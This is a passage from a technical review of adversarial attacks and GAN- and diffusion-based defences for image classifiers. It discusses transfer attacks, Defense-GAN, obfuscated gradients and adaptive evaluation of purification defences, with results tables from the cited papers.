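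The choice of source model also matters more than the main results suggest. In an appendix that uses a Wide ResNet as the source, AEG caused an error rate of 40.8% on VGG-16, compared with 69.1% for SGM-Attack. A second version of AEG, labelled "new" without explanation, reached 86.2%. On Inception-v3, even the new version was slightly less effective than DI-Attack, at 89.2% compared with 91.5%.

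The competing attacks worked from fixed classifiers with ordinary training. Bose and colleagues did not run DI-Attack with AEG's finished stand-in as its source, which would have shown how much of AEG's lead comes from the generator and how much from the better stand-in.

### Attacks on defended classifiers

Bose and colleagues also attacked classifiers that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on adversarial examples made against other networks. On CIFAR-10, AEG raised the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained this way from 16.8% to 52.2%, while the best competing attack raised it to 33.1%. On a Wide ResNet, the error rate reached 49.9% with AEG and 28.8% with the best competing attack. Each result comes from a single defended network because training more would have taken too much computation.

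The public CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples resisted the attacks much better. It mislabels 12.9% of clean images, and AEG raised this to only 21.6%. The other attacks reached at most 17.2%, so AEG added about twice as many errors as the strongest of them. On the corresponding MNIST classifier, AEG caused an error rate of 5.9%.

These numbers are low even for attacks that can't see the target. Mądry and colleagues had already caused a 35.8% error rate on their CIFAR-10 classifier with examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Bose and colleagues point out that their own source models were not robust, which makes the attack harder. An attacker who knows that the target went through adversarial training, which matters more here than its architecture, would do well to use a source trained the same way.

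### Transfer attacks in 2026

Bose and colleagues left larger datasets such as ImageNet for later work because training two networks against each other is difficult at that scale. A February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares other generators with attacks that optimise each image separately, but it doesn't include AEG, so it can't show how well the method would do on photographs.

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The attacks use a ResNet-50 as their source model, except for the ensemble attacks and some methods designed for other networks. Wang and colleagues test each attack on five defences and eight ordinary classifiers, including the source model. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent; ViT is a vision transformer.

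| Attack | Approach | Average of all 13 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | gradient with momentum | 38.3 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| DIM | random resizing | 49.6 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 41.4 |
| GE-AdvGAN | generator | 52.2 | 79.8 | 18.1 | 41.2 |
| CDTP | generator | 69.6 | 95.9 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| LTP | generator | 75.1 | 98.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 |
| MEF | gradient, flat maxima | 77.5 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
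| DRA | fine-tuned source model | 86.4 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| OPS | randomly transformed inputs | 91.2 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Bose and colleagues' MI-Attack and DI-Attack use MI-FGSM and DIM, two methods that newer attacks far outperform. A lead over them in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that AEG would be competitive now.

LTP, the best generator, is trained to push a fixed classifier's internal features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. It does about as well as OPS against convolutional networks such as Inception-v3 but is much weaker against ViT. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing families of attacks directly, partly because attackers can combine them. A trained generator also needs only one pass per image, while many of the strongest attacks compute gradients on many altered copies. With that caution, generators have no general advantage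 in transfer.

Most attacks have success rates close to 40% on the adversarially trained classifier, however strong they are elsewhere. The success rate counts every wrong answer, and even one-step FGSM scores 40.0%, so the classifier probably gets most of that 40% wrong without an attack. LTP may cause almost no additional errors. DRA, which does best here, fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. Like the results with AEG's robust stand-ins, DRA's result suggests that improving the source model can matter as much as improving the attack.

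For targeted attacks, the best generator is M3D (Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy), with an average success rate of 46.8%. Its idea is close to AEG's. The generator is trained against two models at once and learns to keep their outputs on its images similar, so the attack depends less on the peculiarities of either model. M3D succeeded 59.0% of the time on Inception-v3 and 32.5% on ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained classifier. L2T, which learns how to transform each image during the attack, averaged 56.6% across the benchmark but also succeeded only 0.2% of the time on that classifier.

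## GANs used as defences, and how they fared under adaptive attack

Unlike adversarial training, a GAN can protect a classifier without changing its weights, by replacing each input with a similar image from the generator before classification. Other defences use the discriminator, usually while the classifier is training. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests. The value of those results depends on whether anyone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

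### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and kept only its generator $G$. To classify an image $x$, their method first looks for the noise vector that produces the most similar image:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. An exact search is not feasible, so Defense-GAN takes $L$ gradient steps from each of $R$ random starting points and keeps the best result. This took 0.17 seconds per image with 50 steps and ten starting points, and the time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

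A generator's range is the set of all images it can produce. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to the range, because the GAN had learned to imitate them. They also expected adversarial changes to push an image away from the range, so the nearest generated image should keep the content and lose most of the adversarial change. The claim about adversarial changes is only a hypothesis, but a theorem supports the one about clean images. If the networks have enough capacity and training succeeds, the average distance from a clean image to the range approaches zero.

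The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) shows both how the defence works and where it is weak. The classifier gets the FGSM example (0.25, 0.45, −0.15) wrong. If the defender uses the generator from the latent-search example, which turns $z$ into (0.5 − 0.2$z$, 0.2 + 0.1$z$, 0.1), the nearest point to this example that it can produce is (0.2, 0.35, 0.1), at $z = 1.5$. This point scores 0.15, so the defence corrects the mistake. But the classifier gets every generated point beyond $z = 1.8$ wrong, and an attacker can move the nearest point there with a budget of just over 0.3, compared with the budget of just over 0.225 needed to fool the classifier without the defence.

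Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers with 200 steps and ten starting points. On MNIST, accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% under three white-box attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, accuracy under white-box FGSM was 88% to 90% for three of the classifiers and 63% for the fourth, which scored only 75% on clean images. The table compares the white-box results with black-box ones, for which the attacker ran FGSM on two substitute networks. It gives accuracies in per cent for a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale.

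| Data and classifier | Clean, no defence | White-box FGSM, no defence | White-box FGSM, Defense-GAN | Black-box FGSM, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 99.7 | 21.7 | 98.8 | 91.4–93.1 |
| MNIST, B | 96.2 | 2.2 | 95.6 | 88.4–90.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, A | 93.4 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 47.9–58.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, C | 93.3 | 13.9 | 89.6 | 48.7–52.9 |

The defended classifiers did much better against white-box attackers, who knew everything, than against black-box attackers, who knew almost nothing and used a substitute network. This can't reflect their real robustness, because a white-box attacker can use a substitute network too. Classifier A's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under the best white-box attack is therefore at most about 48%, not 88%. The white-box attacks failed because their gradients, which have to be computed backwards through all 200 steps of the search, were of little use.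 Samangouei and colleagues saw this difficulty as an advantage of their method.

The defence also depends heavily on how well the search works. On MNIST, with 100 steps and a single starting point, one classifier's accuracy was 70% on clean digits and 53% under black-box FGSM. Using 20 starting points raised these to 99.7% and 94.6%. More steps always improved accuracy on clean digits, but beyond a few hundred they lowered accuracy under attack, because the generator began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

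### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood white-box attacks, though none offered a proof. Seven of the defences, including Defense-GAN, relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which means that the design of the defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. They describe three ways this can happen:

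- An operation such as rounding makes the gradient zero, undefined or wrong.
- The defence is random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next.
- The computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control, as it can in Defense-GAN's search.

None of these removes the adversarial examples. Suppose the three-input classifier rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05. Very small changes no longer affect its score, so the gradient at (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) is zero and FGSM leaves the input as it is. But the classifier still gets (0.25, 0.45, −0.15) wrong, and an attacker can still find that input, for example by attacking the version without rounding.

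Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the limits its inventors had set. They replaced unusable gradients with approximations and averaged over any random choices the defence made. Six of the seven defences failed completely, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, failed partially. The table gives four of the results as percentage accuracies. Perturbation budgets and datasets differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

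| Defence | Data | Reported under attack | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Coarse pixel encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 91.6–98.9 | 55 |

PixelDefend, which is closely related to Defense-GAN, uses a different kind of generative model to move an image towards a more probable one nearby. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. The coarse pixel encoding did harm, since adversarial training alone left about 50% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues could not refute Mądry and colleagues' robustness claims for adversarial training, and they found no sign that it hides gradients.

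They tested Defense-GAN in two ways. First they assumed that the search always finds the nearest generated image. An attacker then only needs a misclassified generated image that is close to the original, because the defence will leave it unchanged. They found such an image every time, with changes that were on average 46% larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier. Song and colleagues' latent search had also found misclassified generated images, but these did not have to resemble a particular original. An adversarial example can therefore lie in the generator's range, so the hypothesis behind Defense-GAN is false as a general rule.

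These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imprecise and usually ends at a slightly different image, even when the generator can produce the input exactly. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran a second attack using an approximate gradient, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The largest successful changes had a Euclidean length of about 4, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white.

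The 55% accuracy is only an upper bound on the defence's robustness, and it seems to come from the imprecise search rather than from what the generator learned about digits. If the search were exact, the adversarial images from the first test would work again.

Athalye and colleagues say a defence shows signs of hiding gradients when one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, or allowing larger changes to the input does not help the attacker. Another sign is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change fails, because such an attack should fool any classifier. Defense-GAN's original results showed two of these signs. Black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had no size limit, failed on more than 90% of MNIST digits.

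Athalye and colleagues recommend designing an adaptive attack only after the defence is final, and designing a new one after every change to the defence. They compare this final evaluation to testing a model on data it has never seen.

### A critic that judges the classifier's mistakes

AdvGAN uses a discriminator to make adversarial examples look real. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, use one to change the classifier, so that only images that really look like another class can fool it. If their classifier mistakes an altered 1 for a 7, the image should look like a 7 to people as well. They express this as

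$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] + \lambda\,\Delta(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{adv}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the distributions of real and adversarial images, each paired with a label. An adversarial image is paired with the label it was meant to produce. The pairing matters because without labels, an almost invisible change would already make the two distributions nearly identical.

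The critic estimates this difference. It has one output per class and learns, for example, to distinguish real sevens from other digits altered to pass as sevens. A fixed gradient algorithm replaces the generator. It alters each image to increase the probability of a wrong class until the classifier is as confident as it usually is on real images. The classifier then learns to label clean images correctly and to make its adversarial examples hard for the critic to distinguish from real images.

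Standard adversarial training treats attacked images as constants when it updates the weights. Matyasko and Chau instead compute the gradient through the steps of the attack, so each update accounts for how the attacked images will change with the weights. This resembles the penalty in *Machine vs Machine*, and it also requires second derivatives, which slows training.

They tested the method on MNIST only. For each digit, they divided the length of the smallest change that fooled the classifier by the length of the image. They also showed people images made by their own high-confidence attack. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network.

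| Training | Error on clean digits (%) | Smallest change, Carlini–Wagner | Altered images that people assign to the attacker's class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.148 | 2.5 |
| FGSM examples | 0.55 | 0.191 | 19.1 |
| Margin maximisation | 0.54 | 0.225 | 81.8 |
| Critic | 0.93 | 0.278 | 92.3 |

Fooling the classifier required changes almost twice as large with the critic as with ordinary training, and people usually agreed with the classifier's "mistakes". But Matyasko and Chau's earlier method, which increases the distance between images and the decision boundary, had already reached 81.8% without a critic. The comparison also leaves out training on PGD examples, the strongest alternative at the time.

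The human study covers only images made with the attack used in training, though run for many more steps, so it does not show that every image that fools the classifier looks like another class. Matyasko and Chau used three white-box attacks, but none designed specifically against the finished classifier. This omission may matter less than it did for Defense-GAN, because the critic is discarded after training and the attacker faces an ordinary network. Still, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for only 1,000 steps instead of the usual 10,000, and a longer run might have found smaller changes that fool the classifier.

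### A discriminator that reads the classifier's scores

In GanDef, the discriminator never sees an image. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, give it the classifier's scores for all the classes, and it has to guess whether the image was clean or attacked. If $s$ is the correct answer, the game is

$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(C(x), y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(s \mid C(x))\big]$$

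The classifier $C$ tries to label clean and attacked images correctly while producing scores that don't show which images were attacked. This should make it rely on features that the attack can't alter. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is adversarial training on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples. Training fluctuated at first, so Liu and colleagues changed the classifier's loss to apply the discriminator's term only to attacked images.

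They prove that at the ideal solution of the game, the scores are independent of whether the image was attacked, and they conclude that the classifier can defend against adversarial examples. The proof covers only the attacks used in training. Independence alone is also not enough for a defence. If there were equally many threes and eights, an attack that swapped the scores of the two classes would make every answer wrong without changing the overall distribution of scores. The ordinary classification loss has to rule this out.

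The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 82.06 | 56.18 | 48.33 |
| Clean images and PGD examples | 83.70 | 52.21 | 43.48 |
| GanDef | 84.05 | 54.14 | 45.62 |
| GanDef, discriminator also used in testing | 63.97 | 87.61 | 73.56 |

Adding the discriminator while keeping the same training mixture raises accuracy under PGD by about two points. Training on PGD examples alone still gives higher accuracy under attack, so the discriminator offers at most a slightly different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

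GanDef-Comb, in the bottom row, keeps the discriminator as a detector. Its accuracy under attack apparently counts an attacked image as correct if the classifier gets it wrong but the discriminator flags it. If so, the discriminator catches about half of the classifier's errors under PGD, but rejects about a quarter of the clean images that the classifier gets right. Liu and colleagues calculate that this version has the highest overall accuracy only if more than 41.7% of all inputs are attacks.

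Liu and colleagues describe no attack that targets the discriminator. Plain GanDef doesn't need one because it discards the discriminator after training, but the omission is serious for GanDef-Comb. Its 73.56% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or ignores it. Such figures can mean little, as Athalye and colleagues had shown with another detector, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence. Without using any knowledge of that detector, they made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless.

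GanDef-Comb's success is also evidence that training did not reach the solution in the proof. At that solution, the scores contain no information about the attack, so no discriminator could do better than guessing.

### The discriminator as the classifier

*Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Lindqvist and Izmailov, 2020) uses its GAN's discriminator as the classifier. The discriminator has a "real" and a "fake" label for every class, which makes 20 labels for MNIST. The generator takes an image rather than random numbers and returns a modified copy. To classify an image, the method passes it through the generator and then adds the discriminator's probabilities for the two labels of each class, such as "real 3" and "fake 3".

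They report 98.07% accuracy on MNIST and 73.90% on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, close to ordinary classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 (about 25 on the 0–255 scale), accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.79%. Bartoldson and colleagues later set a record that was lower than this, at a budget of 8, but they tested their network against a far stronger set of attacks.

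Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that existing attacks exploit classifiers trained by gradient descent, and that training a classifier in a minimax game brings it to a point where these attacks fail. This argument does not work because an attack needs the gradient of the finished network with respect to its input, regardless of how the network was trained. Every GAN generator learns from this same gradient of a discriminator. They also state that their method does not mask gradients, but they describe neither an adaptive attack nor a test that would support this, so their results provide little evidence about its robustness.

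### Purification with diffusion models

Later defences use diffusion models to clean an image before classifying it, as Defense-GAN did, an approach now called purification. The best known, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and then uses the diffusion model to remove it step by step. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial change, and the denoising to restore the picture. DiffPure needs no search for a noise vector, but it combines a long computation with randomness, two of the features that hide gradients.

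Early tests of diffusion purifiers often used an approximate gradient that treats the purifier as returning its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works for blurring or JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. DiffPure's own evaluation used a better method, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned it because its gradients depended on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient through every denoising step and averaged it over many random runs. Under this attack, DiffPure classified 45.83% of images correctly, compared with 90.49% without an attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the same figure and another evaluation that found the original gains were overestimated.

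Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion models against an attacker who also knew the random numbers in advance, and found that the models had little ability to remove adversarial changes. The randomness had kept attackers from finding effective directions in which to change an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image's behaviour and mostly smooth or redirect the adversarial change.

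Randomness protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying, as with the coin toss between two classifiers. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual tests underestimate this risk because they use only one random run per image. It also argues that averaging gradients over all random runs can weaken an attack, and its own attack concentrates on the runs that are easier to fool.

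In *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that a gradient attack in effect takes control of the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces images the classifier gets wrong. They attribute the earlier good results to inaccurate gradients and single-run tests, and report that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation corrects both.

On CIFAR-10, *TARO* (2026) used one of their attacks, which makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser has trouble removing. The attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. It keeps the image perceptually similar to the original but sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so the result is not comparable with DiffPure's 45.83%. TARO's own purifier did substantially better, but that result comes from its developers.

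In a smaller test with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD against a diffusion purifier with only nine denoising steps. The purifier's worst-case robustness was 14.1%, or nine of 64 images that had been classified correctly before the attack. This is only a rough indication, because the sample was tiny and the defence was weakened. Even this small test took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

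Because of this cost, evaluations often use few images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) both report results on 512 test images. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about four percentage points in either direction, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. Both papers use PGD with gradients averaged over random runs, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* also adapts its attacks to the extra step in its own purifier.

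New purifiers face much better tests than Defense-GAN did in 2018, but the tests still vary. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that averaged PGD is more effective against them. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. If a purifier beats an adversarially trained classifier in such a comparison, part of its lead may come from the choice of attack.
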